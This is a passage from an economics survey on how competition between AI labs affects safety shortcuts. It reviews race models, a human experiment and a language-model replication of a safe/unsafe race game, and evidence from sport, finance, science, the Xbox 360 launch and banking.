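- E = (1 − λ) − λL, what a firm releasing alone can expect to earn in the first period. Choi and colleagues assume that it is negative, so that an early release loses money by itself.
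- G = δ × P × (k − ½), the gain from getting in first. Here δ is the weight of the second period and P is the probability that both technologies are safe.

If G is larger than the loss |E|, each firm releases early whatever the other does. If G is smaller than half the loss, both wait. The lower threshold is half the loss because two firms that both release early share the market and so share the loss. Between the two thresholds, each firm does what it expects its rival to do, so there are two equilibria, one in which both wait and one in which both release early. Choi and colleagues attribute the second to the fear of missing out.

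An example illustrates how much depends on k. Suppose a technology has a 55 per cent chance of being unsafe, L and δ are both 1, and the two firms' risks are moderately correlated, so that there is about a 33 per cent chance that both technologies are safe. The loss from an early release is then 0.10.

| First mover's later share, k | Gain from getting in first, G | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
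| 60% | 0.03 | Both wait and test |
| 70% | 0.07 | Both wait, or both release early out of fear |
| 90% | 0.13 | Both release early |

In all three rows, both firms would be better off if both waited. Each expects about 0.29 if both wait and 0.24 if both release early. This is close to cutting corners as defined earlier, because two firms that cared only about their joint profit would have tested first. Firms are more likely to rush when their technologies are similar. If both build on the same methods, either both products are safe or neither is, so a firm with a safe product is more likely to face a rival later and gains more from having entered the market first.

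With imperfect tests, competition can also have the opposite effect. When beta tests reveal little and the technologies are alike, the best way to find out whether a product is safe is to let a competitor release one. Each firm then waits for the other to run the experiment, even though their joint profit would be higher if they both released. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. For L = δ = 1, they find three regimes as the probability of an unsafe technology rises:

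- **Race to the bottom.** The risk is below two thirds and the first-mover advantage is large. At a risk of 60 per cent, k has to exceed 75 per cent.
- **Insufficient entry.** The first-mover advantage is too small for the level of risk, or the risk lies between about 67 and 73 per cent.
- **No distortion.** The risk is above about 73 per cent, and nobody releases early with or without a rival.

The error that marks a regime occurs only at some combinations of test quality and correlation, so firms in the first regime don't always race. The map also assumes that firms coordinate on the better equilibrium when there are two. If they act out of fear instead, races to the bottom become much more common and occur even in the second regime.

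Choi and colleagues judge these outcomes by the firms' joint profit, which is not the same as the public interest. A monopolist releases at the right time only if its liability reflects the harm it could do to others, scaled down for the benefits to consumers that it cannot charge for. When the possible harm to society is large, it is usually best for both firms to wait, so some of the "insufficient" entry in the second regime may be good for society.

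### More firms in the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of rivals affects safety. Firms in the model compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe when AGI arrives rises.

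A seminar version of *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) explains that an extra rival weakens a firm's reason to race, because the firm's own effort has less effect on who wins. But the firm also has less reason to be careful, because its haste causes a catastrophe only if it finishes first, which becomes less likely as the field grows. On balance, each firm devotes a larger share of its resources to speed as more firms enter, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists behind the research work.

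A market with five serious contenders may have fewer ruinous price cuts but more rushed releases than a market with two. Besanko and colleagues suspected that a third firm would soften a price war. Driving out a rival benefits every surviving firm, so each has less reason to take on the losses itself. Being first to AGI benefits only the winner, so adding competitors doesn't weaken the incentive to rush in the same way.

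When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race to build AGI even though reaching it has a negative expected value for them. According to Dziuda, a firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also increases risk when the number of firms is above the critical level, but with fewer firms it may make AGI safer, because each firm has enough to spend on both speed and safety.

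Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes the same reasoning to an extreme. In Tan's game, a catastrophe harms both players equally, whichever of them deploys the system. The harm therefore cancels out when a player compares going first with waiting, so the catastrophe deters neither player, however large it is. This result assumes that waiting does nothing to protect the player who waits. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the risk does not cancel out for the leader, because the leader's own precautions determine whether the disaster happens. Tan finds that holding the player who deploys an unsafe system liable also restores a reason to wait.

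### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much competition speeds labs up. Gan models three labs passing through a takeoff period, which starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to put into making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the remainder serves customers. Since safety's share is fixed, competition affects safety research by making labs move faster, which leaves less time for that research before each new level of capability.

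Each of the three labs has two reasons to go faster than they would choose together. The first, which Gan calls the contest, is that arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start multiplies its odds against a given rival by 2.5. The second, which Gan calls the hazard externality, is that a lab counts only a third of the catastrophe risk its speed creates, because the other two labs stand to lose as much as it does. The table shows the effect of removing these reasons one at a time. The months in the third row follow from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

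| What drives the labs | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and hazard externality | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Hazard externality only | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Neither (one common rule for all labs) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the extra risk that comes from the contest depends on whether Gan removes the contest or the hazard externality first. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 per cent, which closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts the risk to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The average over the two orders is about 65 per cent. The order matters because the contest and the externality multiply each other's effects.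 A lab that counts only a third of the risk gives three times the weight to every private gain from speed, including its better odds of winning.

These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. The contest plays a large role partly because of that choice, since nothing else in the model could explain such speed. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 per cent of the gap if Gan removes it first and 20 per cent if Gan removes it second, or 44 per cent on average. The direction of the contest's effect is more certain than its size. If an early arrival had half as much effect on the odds, the three labs would take about 29 months and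 the risk would be 49 per cent.

A lab that slows down alone does little to reduce the risk. If it adopts the pace of the common rule, its two rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk falls to 57 per cent, and this reduction is 27 per cent of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model gives a similar but more hopeful result, since a firm that can credibly commit to caution also causes its rivals to slow. But Gan shows that when one lab slows slightly from an equal race, its rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what every lab keeps regardless of who wins.

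Labs also offset part of the benefit of better safety research by moving faster. If each month of research taught them 25 per cent more, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 per cent at an unchanged pace. Because the labs speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent.

### Errors that cost the firm money

In all of these models, safety makes it harder to win, but it can be an advantage when it prevents everyday errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies several firms that build products on one provider's language model. In one example, the firms are travel agencies whose chatbots may give customers unqualified legal advice. Each such accident loses the agency money or damages its reputation. Safety training makes accidents rarer, which lowers the agency's cost of serving each customer.

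Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise their joint profit. An agency with fewer accidents can serve more customers and take business from the others, and it gains more this way when their products are close substitutes. The wish to take business from rivals therefore makes the agencies more careful, whereas in Gan's model it makes labs hurry.

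The provider's safety training, by contrast, benefits every agency, but the fees it negotiates don't capture the full benefit, so it may invest too little. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks and assumes that the agencies bear the cost of their accidents. The result therefore applies better to rude, wrong or embarrassing answers than to a model that helps a stranger attack a power grid. A lab under competitive pressure could plausibly reduce such answers while neglecting catastrophic risks.

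### What the models leave out

None of the models of AI competition shows a market tipping towards one dominant firm. Each includes some kind of lead, but being ahead does not help a firm extend its lead.

| Model | What being ahead means | How the lead develops |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Higher capability | It doesn't; each team draws its capability once |
| Choi and colleagues | An earlier release | It shifts market share once, from one half to k |
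| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Reaching AGI first | The first arrival decides the prize |
| Gan | An earlier arrival | Each lab fixes its research share at the start |
| Tan | Deploying first | The first deployment decides the prize |

Some related work lets competitors' positions change over time. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams choose in every round whether to pay for safety precautions, and they share each round's market income in proportion to their speed. They race to complete a set number of development steps, but being ahead doesn't make the next step easier. The race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), an experiment with human players, also changes from round to round but has no market that tips. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a leader and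 a laggard over time, and whether the two can avoid a race depends on the gap between them. However, their model is about an agreement between great powers rather than competition for customers.

The claim that pressure on safety peaks before the market tips is therefore an inference from two groups of models. The pricing models show that a step forward is often worth most while the outcome is open. The safety models show that a firm does less safety work, or goes faster, when getting ahead is worth more to it. The three-step market joins these results only by assuming that a shortcut costs the same in every position, and this assumption matters a great deal.

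A fine or a lawsuit may well cost a firm about the same whether it is level with its rival or ahead, but the harm from losing customers depends on the stake. Suppose the only penalty for a shortcut is that accidents drive customers to the rival. If this takes 3 points off the firm's chance of gaining the step, the shortcut still adds 2 points on balance, and the firm takes it in every open position. If accidents take off 6 points, the firm never takes it. The size of the stake doesn't affect either choice, because it multiplies the gain and the loss alike. For dangers that customers notice quickly, a close contest could make labs more careful. The case for a peak in pressure is strongest for dangers that customers cannot see, or that appear only after they have chosen a product.

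### Shortcuts that cause harm later

A lab cannot fix some safety shortcuts later, even if the market has tipped and it has time to spare. Before it trains a model, it has to decide which dangerous material to keep out of the training data, and it cannot recall stolen weights. Research into how to control more capable models also takes time, and a lab that neglects it for two years cannot catch up in the month before a release.

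In Gan's model, safety research builds a stock of knowledge that makes all later AI systems safer. Without a year of that research at the usual rate, a lab faces about 2.8 times the danger at every later level of capability. Most of the harm from early neglect comes near the end, because the calibration puts three quarters of the total risk in the second half of the climb in capability, which racing labs complete in the last three of their 18 months.

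Choi and colleagues assume instead that a firm can stop the harm from an unsafe product by withdrawing it. That is realistic for a chatbot with a weak filter, which a lab can take offline or repair in days. How long a shortcut's effects last depends on which safety work the lab skipped. A lab can recover more easily from postponing a test than from never developing it.

Accidents can happen well after the shortcuts that cause them. Suppose firms in the three-step market cut corners when they are tied or one step apart, and each shortcut leaves a flaw that comes to light six steps later. About three quarters of the flaws then surface after the market has tipped. Even with a delay of only three steps, 42 per cent do. An observer who counted accidents would see fairly few during the contest and more afterwards, and might blame the winner's current conduct for accidents caused by choices it made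 while it still had a rival.

Delay also changes which firm has reason to take shortcuts. A firm that loses the market may be bankrupt or gone by the time the harm arrives, so it may count the cost only for the case in which it wins. Suppose a shortcut costs 4, which the winner pays after the market tips. At a tie, each firm has an even chance of having to pay, so it expects to lose 2, less than the 2.56 that the shortcut is worth. A leader one step ahead has a 76 per cent chance of winning and expects to pay about 3 for a shortcut worth 2.13, so it holds back. The follower expects to pay about 1 and takes the shortcut. It still does so two steps behind, where the shortcut is worth only 1.22, because its expected cost is 0.29. Both firms in this market stop at a gap of two steps when costs are immediate, but when costs are delayed, the leader stops as soon as it gets ahead and the follower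 continues until it has lost.

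## Who cuts corners: evidence from experiments and earlier races

In the three-step market, a shortcut was worth as much to the leader as to the follower. But in the clearest field data from real contests, competitors just behind the leaders take more risk than either the leaders or those far behind. When rivals cannot see who is ahead, they all tend to hurry. Most of this evidence comes from sport, finance, science and paid experiments, and none of it compares a tipping market with one where rivalry never ends.

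### Speeding up and gambling

Who takes a shortcut depends partly on what the shortcut does. Skipping a test can save time, which raises a firm's chance of gaining the next step. It can also be a gamble in which the firm moves ahead if the untested product works and falls behind if it fails in public.

Suppose a firm in the three-step market can take a bet that moves it one step forward or one step back with equal probability. The bet is worth the average of the firm's chances of final victory from those two positions, minus its current chance. The table compares the bet's value with that of the earlier 5-point speed-up, again with a final prize of 100.

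| Firm's position | Value of the speed-up | Value of the even bet |
|---|---|---|
| Two steps behind | 1.2 | 4.9 |
| One step behind | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Level | 2.6 | 0 |
| One step ahead | 2.1 | −4.3 |
| Two steps ahead | 1.2 | −4.9 |

The leader would lose more from a step back than it would gain from a step forward, so it refuses the bet to protect its lead. The follower has little left to lose, so it gambles. Level rivals want speed but gain nothing from the bet. In this market, no firm can fall so far behind that its position is hopeless. If larger gaps were possible, a firm ten steps behind would still be nine behind after winning its bet, and in theory it would give up.

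A follower therefore has two reasons to cut corners, one more than a leader with a close rival. Which of them cuts corners more often depends on how much skipping safety work is like taking a gamble.

### A race played for money

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports the most direct test, an online experiment that Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran in 2024 and 2025. They analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. Each player ran a company in a technology race. In every round, without knowing the rival's choice, the player chose either Safe, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved it forward one and a half.

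The race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth and each later round, it had a 20 per cent chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both played Safe and 2 each if both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6.

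At the end of the race, a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The loser never suffered a setback. For players who make the same move in every round, these rules give the following expected earnings.

| Maximum risk | Safe against Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Unsafe against Unsafe |
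|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, always playing Unsafe earns more than always playing Safe, whatever the rival does. At the two higher levels, matching the rival earns more. But players could also mix their moves. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the whole prize by half a step. Even at the 90 per cent level, that move carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback and raises expected earnings from 59 to 99. At the 10 per cent level, it raises them to 109, only slightly more.

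That may help explain why the main hypothesis failed. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han had publicly registered their prediction that people would play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60. But people played Unsafe about 56 per cent of the time at both levels. The researchers had also expected people's taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe moves, but it did not. People played Unsafe significantly more often, about 64 per cent of the time, at a maximum risk of 10 per cent, but the researchers added that level after seeing the first results, so the comparison was not part of the original plan.

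The findings about rivals and position come from exploratory analysis, so they are weaker evidence than a successful preregistered test would have been. The clearest pattern was imitation. Players were more likely to play Unsafe if their rival had just done so (log-odds coefficient +0.607, p = 0.002). This multiplies the odds by about 1.8, which would raise a 50 per cent chance of playing Unsafe to 65 per cent.

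The coefficient for position was −0.296 for each step of lead (p = 0.048), which would lower a 50 per cent chance to 43 per cent, but only when both players had played Safe in the previous round. A second coefficient, +0.466 (p = 0.011), reverses the effect for players who had just played Unsafe themselves. When the coefficients are added up, the effect of a lead therefore differs from one situation to another.

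| Moves in the previous round | Change in the odds of Unsafe per step of lead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −8% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

Only the first row corresponds to a single coefficient with its own significance test. When the analysis leaves out the interactions between position and previous moves, position has no significant effect. So the claim in the experiment's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is well supported only for pairs that both played Safe in the previous round. The evidence that people copy a rival's shortcut is much stronger, but it still shows only an association, because a player's move depends on the whole history of the race and the analysis cannot isolate the effect of one round on the next.

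The payoffs also gave a trailing player a reason to gamble. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could play Unsafe without expecting a penalty. The experiment is a fair model of a firm that will be bankrupt before the harm from its product appears, but it is less informative about a trailing firm that would have to pay for its accidents whether it won or lost.

The experiment varied only the maximum risk. Every pair had the same rival structure, prize and rules for winning, so the results cannot show whether pressure on safety peaks before a market tips. To test that, researchers could let a lead improve a player's odds on the next step in some pairs and start other pairs level in every round. They could then compare how often people play Unsafe at each gap between the players.

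### The same race with language models

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the race with language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human average of 56 per cent, and three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

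The models also differed in what they responded to. Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest. Gemini 3 Flash played it 100 per cent of the time at the lowest level and 54 per cent at the highest, while GPT-5-nano stayed between 12 and 15 per cent at every level. The best predictor of a player's next move was the rival's last move for humans and Claude Sonnet 5, but the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano.

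In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano's behaviour fitted the idea that players who are behind take more risks. It played Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. But when the prompt told it to act as an executive with a strong appetite for risk, it played Unsafe more often when leading (63 per cent) than when last (50 per cent). Pham and colleagues suspect a selection effect: Unsafe moves are faster, so a player who makes many of them is more likely to be in front. The human data has the same problem, since winners had played Unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers. Comparisons of leading and trailing labs will have it too, because a lab may be ahead because it took shortcuts earlier.

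It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 per cent. They ran this test on Qwen alone, so the seven models in the main comparison may have understood the game better. Even so, changing the executive's described appetite for risk from lowest to highest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 points, depending on the model. Swings that large make the simulations a poor guide to how people running a lab would respond to a rival.

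### Weightlifters and fund managers

Risk is unusually easy to measure in weightlifting because athletes must announce the weight they will attempt. A heavier weight earns a better score if lifted, but the attempt is more likely to fail. Each athlete gets six attempts and can see the rankings between them. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes and 41,550 observations from the Olympics and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. The data allow comparisons of the same athlete at different ranks within a single competition, which remove most differences in strength and training.

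Athletes took more risk the lower they ranked, down to sixth place, and less risk below that. In sixth place, an athlete announced a weight at least 1.8 kg heavier than the same athlete would have in first, about half the usual increase between attempts. Athletes in eighteenth place or lower announced weights no different from those of leaders. Athletes showed all three kinds of behaviour: leaders protected their position, close followers gambled, and distant followers stopped gambling.

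The size of the prizes also seems to matter. In a simpler version of the analysis, risk rose most between neighbouring ranks from first to second place (0.40 kg) and from third to fourth (0.24 kg), where competitors are just short of a gold medal or of any medal. If firms behave the same way, a winner-take-most market should give the firm in second place a particularly strong reason to gamble, as long as first place is within reach.

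Fund managers take risks with other people's money, which makes their position closer to an AI lab's than that of a weightlifter, whose failed lift mostly hurts the lifter. Investors tend to move their savings into the funds that did best over the calendar year. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) explains that this gives a manager who is behind at mid-year a reason to take more risk, since reaching the top brings in far more money than a slightly worse result would lose. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* (Brown, Harlow and Starks, 1996) examined 334 growth-oriented funds from 1976 to 1991 and found that funds losing at mid-year increased their volatility over the rest of the year more than funds that were winning.

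Later studies of funds disagreed, and Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, traced the disagreement to a statistical bias. Sorting funds by their mid-year results also partly sorts them by how much risk they took. In a rising market, for example, cautious funds tend to fall behind. Their risk may then rise back towards its normal level, which looks like gambling to catch up even if no manager has reacted to the rankings. After correcting for this bias, Schwarz still found that trailing managers increased risk.

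*The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting*, a working paper from the US Office of Financial Research, found that hedge funds at the bottom of the mid-year ranking had second-half volatility 0.2 per cent higher on average than those at the top. Laggards accounted for most of the effect, but the best performers also increased their risk. *Leading-Effect, Risk-Taking and Sabotage in Two-Stage Tournaments*, a study of professional teams, found no support for any of the effects that theory predicts, including extra risk-taking by the team behind. Competitors who are behind therefore often take more risk, but not always, and leaders are not always cautious.

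### Scientists who cannot see their rivals

Unlike weightlifters and fund managers, scientists racing to publish often don't know even roughly where they stand, because rival teams keep their progress secret until they finish. No team can visibly pull ahead, so each must decide how careful to be without knowing whether it is in front. Of all the field evidence, this comes closest to a contest between rivals who are level, and the shortcut is less careful work rather than a riskier strategy.

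Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, model a scientist who chooses how long to work on a project before publishing. Let Q(m) be the quality reached after time m, r the rate at which the scientist discounts later rewards, F the credit for finishing first and S the credit for finishing second. The best moment to stop satisfies

Q′(m)/Q(m) = r + h × (F − S)/A

where A is the credit the scientist expects on average and h is how quickly the chance of finishing first falls with extra work. The left-hand side is the percentage gain in quality from working a little longer, which shrinks over time. A larger right-hand side means stopping earlier. The importance of the project cancels out of this condition, so an important project leads to haste only because it attracts more rivals.

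Hill and Stein tested the model on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The archive suits the question because it calculates or checks objective measures of how well each structure fits the experimental data, which authors cannot inflate. Hill and Stein used what scientists knew before starting work to predict how many citations each protein would attract. They then compared proteins at the 90th and 10th percentiles of predicted citations, in a sample of 16,215 structures from ordinary university and industry teams.

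The more important proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to have teams racing over them, on a base rate of about 6 per cent. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Important proteins might simply be harder to solve. Hill and Stein checked this in several ways:

- Controlling for the size of the protein reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth.
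- When they compared projects by the same lead scientist, the quality gap remained, although the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.
- They looked at 4,219 structures from publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose job is to cover as many proteins as possible and who publish papers on only 19 per cent of their structures. In these groups, quality fell less with importance, and the important proteins took slightly longer.
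- In a survey experiment across several sciences, they randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks.

The genomics groups work on similar problems but have less to gain from being first, so the comparison with them is probably the best field evidence that competition itself lowers the quality of work.

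The prize for winning these races is modest. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams beaten to publication receive 21 per cent fewer citations, so the runner-up keeps most of the credit. If citations were the whole reward and each team had an even chance, (F − S)/A would be about 0.23. If the loser got nothing, it would be 2, and the same risk of losing would weigh more than eight times as heavily in the decision to stop early. This extrapolates well beyond the protein data, but it suggests that a winner-take-most market could cause much more haste than a race for citations.

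Other teams later repair most of the damage to quality by solving the same proteins again, which usually takes a whole new experiment costing about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that improving the rushed structures has cost a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

### The Xbox 360

Microsoft's Xbox 360 shows how a company may rush out a product when competing to establish a platform. It went on sale in North America on 22 November 2005, almost a year before Sony's PlayStation 3 on 17 November 2006. In the previous generation, Microsoft had sold roughly 24 million consoles, while Sony had sold more than 150 million. The early start gave Microsoft time to win over players and game developers before Sony could respond.

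Many Xbox 360 consoles soon broke down, often with three flashing red lights that owners called the "red ring of death". In July 2007 Microsoft extended its warranty for that fault to three years and announced a charge of $1.05 billion to $1.15 billion to cover repairs. It never published a full failure rate. SquareTrade, a company that sold extended warranties, estimated in 2009 that 23.7 per cent of the Xbox 360s it covered failed within two years, compared with 10 per cent of PlayStation 3s and 2.7 per cent of Nintendo Wiis.

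The journalist Dean Takahashi reported in 2008 that Microsoft's managers knew about quality problems before the launch but went ahead because they expected the problems to subside. If so, the company knowingly accepted a higher risk of defects to be early, though it probably did not foresee how much they would cost. But the case cannot prove that the race caused the fault. Microsoft later blamed connections inside the console that cracked as it heated and cooled, and a few more months of testing might not have revealed this. It is also a single case that people remember because it went wrong, while rushed launches that turned out well get much less attention.

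It is hard to say whether Microsoft was behind or level when it took the risk. It had sold far fewer consoles than Sony, but a new generation partly resets the competition because games for the new machines do not run on the old ones. No company came to dominate the new generation. The Xbox 360 and the PlayStation 3 each eventually sold more than 80 million units, and the Wii, released a year after the Xbox 360, sold about 100 million.

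Microsoft nevertheless seems to have believed that an early lead would be decisive. In May 2008, when the Xbox 360 became the first of the three consoles to reach 10 million sales in the United States, Microsoft's games chief, Don Mattrick, said history showed that the first console to reach that mark wins its generation. A firm that expects a market to tip has the same reason to hurry even if the market never tips.

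## What the winner does after the market has tipped

In the three-step market, a shortcut gains a firm nothing once one firm has won. In a real market, the winner still loses customers and has to replace them, so some competitive pressure remains. How far that pressure falls is a separate question from how the winner uses the slack.

### How far the pressure falls

Chen (2011), in *How do Switching Costs Affect Market Concentration and Prices in Network Industries?*, extends the earlier model by Chen, Doraszelski and Harrington to customers who can change supplier at a cost. Two firms compete for a population of 20. One customer at a time comes to the market, often because an old product has worn out, and chooses the firm whose product has the highest value:

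value of firm i's product = θ × (share of the population using it) − price − k (if the customer last used the rival's product) + personal taste

In Chen's main example, the strength of the network effect (θ) is 2.2, the switching cost (k) is 1, and each product has a 6 per cent chance of wearing out in any period.

Both firms begin by charging less than zero. When one pulls ahead, both raise their prices substantially, and the smaller firm stops trying to catch up because doing so would take a deep discount for a long time. In the long run, the larger firm has about 12 customers to its rival's 4 and earns nearly three times as much. Pressure therefore falls after the market tips, but not immediately. The larger firm is well ahead by period 10 but keeps its price below its rival's until period 25.

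Switching costs affect the leader in two opposite ways. A firm with many captive customers is tempted to charge them more and compete less for new ones, which lets the smaller firm catch up. Chen calls this the fat cat effect. Under the top dog effect, the leader competes harder for customers because future switching costs make a large customer base more valuable.

With a switching cost of 1, the top dog effect is stronger and the market tips. When Chen raises the cost to 2, the fat cat effect is stronger. Prices start at about 1 and climb, and the larger firm always charges more than its rival. In the long run its customer base is 43 per cent larger than its rival's, compared with 169 per cent in the market that tips. In these examples, the large firm under the least pressure to compete therefore shares its market with a rival that is also under little pressure. A firm that dominates its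 market has usually had to keep competing for a while after taking the lead.

Customers who can do without the product also limit how far a winner can relax. When the current switching cost rises slightly, a firm that already has every customer raises its price. This price increase is only about a fifth as large when doing without is an attractive choice as when everybody has to buy. This suggests that businesses that could go back to ordinary software or human staff restrain a dominant AI lab even if no rival lab is left.

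The firms in Chen's model face no new entrants and their products never become obsolete, but real winners have to worry about both. Because of the efficiency effect, a credible challenger can restore much of the pressure on a monopolist. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expect the market for the most capable general models to tend towards natural monopoly, because these models cost a great deal to train and little to run. But they also say that a first mover has to keep spending heavily on deployment, marketing and distribution to hold its advantage, and that competition just behind the frontier is intense. A leader that stops improving may therefore soon have cheap models close behind it.

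A new generation of technology can also make a firm's lead worthless, as the iPhone did with BlackBerry's. Switching costs protect a firm only while customers still want the same kind of product.

The winner may also enter another market. Vipra and Korinek point out that general models are useful in so many industries that their makers may end up competing "for the entire economy". A lab that dominated chatbots could still be one of several contenders in medical software or robotics. It might use its profits from the first market to rush out products in the second. If both products ran on the same model, any shortcut in that model would also affect the lab's existing customers.

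### What a winner has to lose

Vipra and Korinek give several reasons why a dominant developer might take more care if the pressure does fall. It has less need to rush, and it bears more of the harm that rushing would cause. Society gains time to understand and regulate the technology, and regulators have fewer developers to watch. A monopolist also tends to sell less than competing firms would, which may be a benefit if the product harms third parties.

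A firm with a valuable position also has more to lose from an accident. Suppose a shortcut saves a firm 2 units and carries a 3 per cent chance of a serious accident. The firm's expected loss depends on the value of its future profits and how much of that value an accident would destroy.

| Firm | Value of future profits | Share that an accident destroys | Expected loss | Takes the shortcut? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
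| One of many rivals | 20 | All of it | 0.6 | Yes |
| Winner whose customers would leave | 100 | All of it | 3.0 | No |
| Winner whose customers cannot leave | 100 | A tenth | 0.3 | Yes |

A dominant position makes a firm careful only if an accident could take that position away. High switching costs make the position more valuable but also harder to lose, so their overall effect on safety is unclear. Even the careful winner in the table, which is worth 100, ignores any harm beyond that amount. A disaster that costs the public 10,000 can cost this firm at most 100, unless it also threatens the owners and managers personally.

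Vipra and Korinek doubt that concentration would be safe. A firm has less reason to invest in quality, including privacy safeguards, when its customers can't easily leave. A dominant firm also has more money for lobbying, which can weaken the rules that would otherwise constrain it in the absence of competition. It may develop dangerous capabilities sooner, because monopoly profits pay for larger models and a dominant buyer can press its suppliers for cheaper chips. Vipra and Korinek therefore recommend that governments keep the market open to entrants and hold the leading developers to safety standards, much as they regulate public utilities.

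Managers may use their slack to make their own work easier, rather than to increase profit or safety. The British economist John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". Giroud and Mueller (2009) tested this idea in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* Between 1985 and 1991, thirty American states passed laws that made hostile takeovers harder, so managers of firms incorporated there had less reason to fear losing their jobs over poor results. Firms' return on assets then fell by 1.5 percentage points in the least competitive fifth of industries, but by only 0.1 points in the most competitive fifth. The average return across all firms was about 7.4 per cent. Wages, overheads and the cost of supplies rose only where competition was weak.

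Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, had already examined the same laws factory by factory. They could compare, for instance, two plants in New York whose owners were incorporated in different states. Managers protected from takeovers closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones. They paid white-collar staff about 4 per cent more, and productivity fell. These managers seem to have avoided difficult decisions rather than tried to build empires. Managers of a dominant AI company might likewise avoid the difficult decision to hold back a finished model because a test went badly.

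But managers who want a quiet life can also be cautious. Gormley and Matsa (2016), in *Playing it safe?*, found that managers shielded by such laws reduced their firms' risk of financial distress, for example by buying companies in other lines of business, even at their shareholders' expense. A manager who wants to avoid trouble could well prefer testing a product for longer to risking a scandal. These studies can't settle the question for AI, because the laws protected managers from shareholders rather than from competitors, and none of the three measured product safety.

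### Banks with something to lose

Economists have most closely studied how a protected market position affects risk-taking in the case of banks. American deposit insurance long charged every bank the same rate, however risky its loans were. Insured depositors had little reason to care what a bank did with their money, so the bank was free to gamble. Its charter, the licence to do business, could discourage it from gambling. While regulation kept rivals out, a bank with a charter could expect years of good profits, which it would lose if it failed.

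*Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (Keeley, 1990) tested whether growing competition had weakened this restraint. If charters became less valuable, banks would have less to lose and might make riskier loans or hold less capital against losses. Keeley found that charter values fell in the 1960s and 1970s and that measures of bank risk rose as they did. Much else changed for banks in those decades, though, so the link could have other causes.

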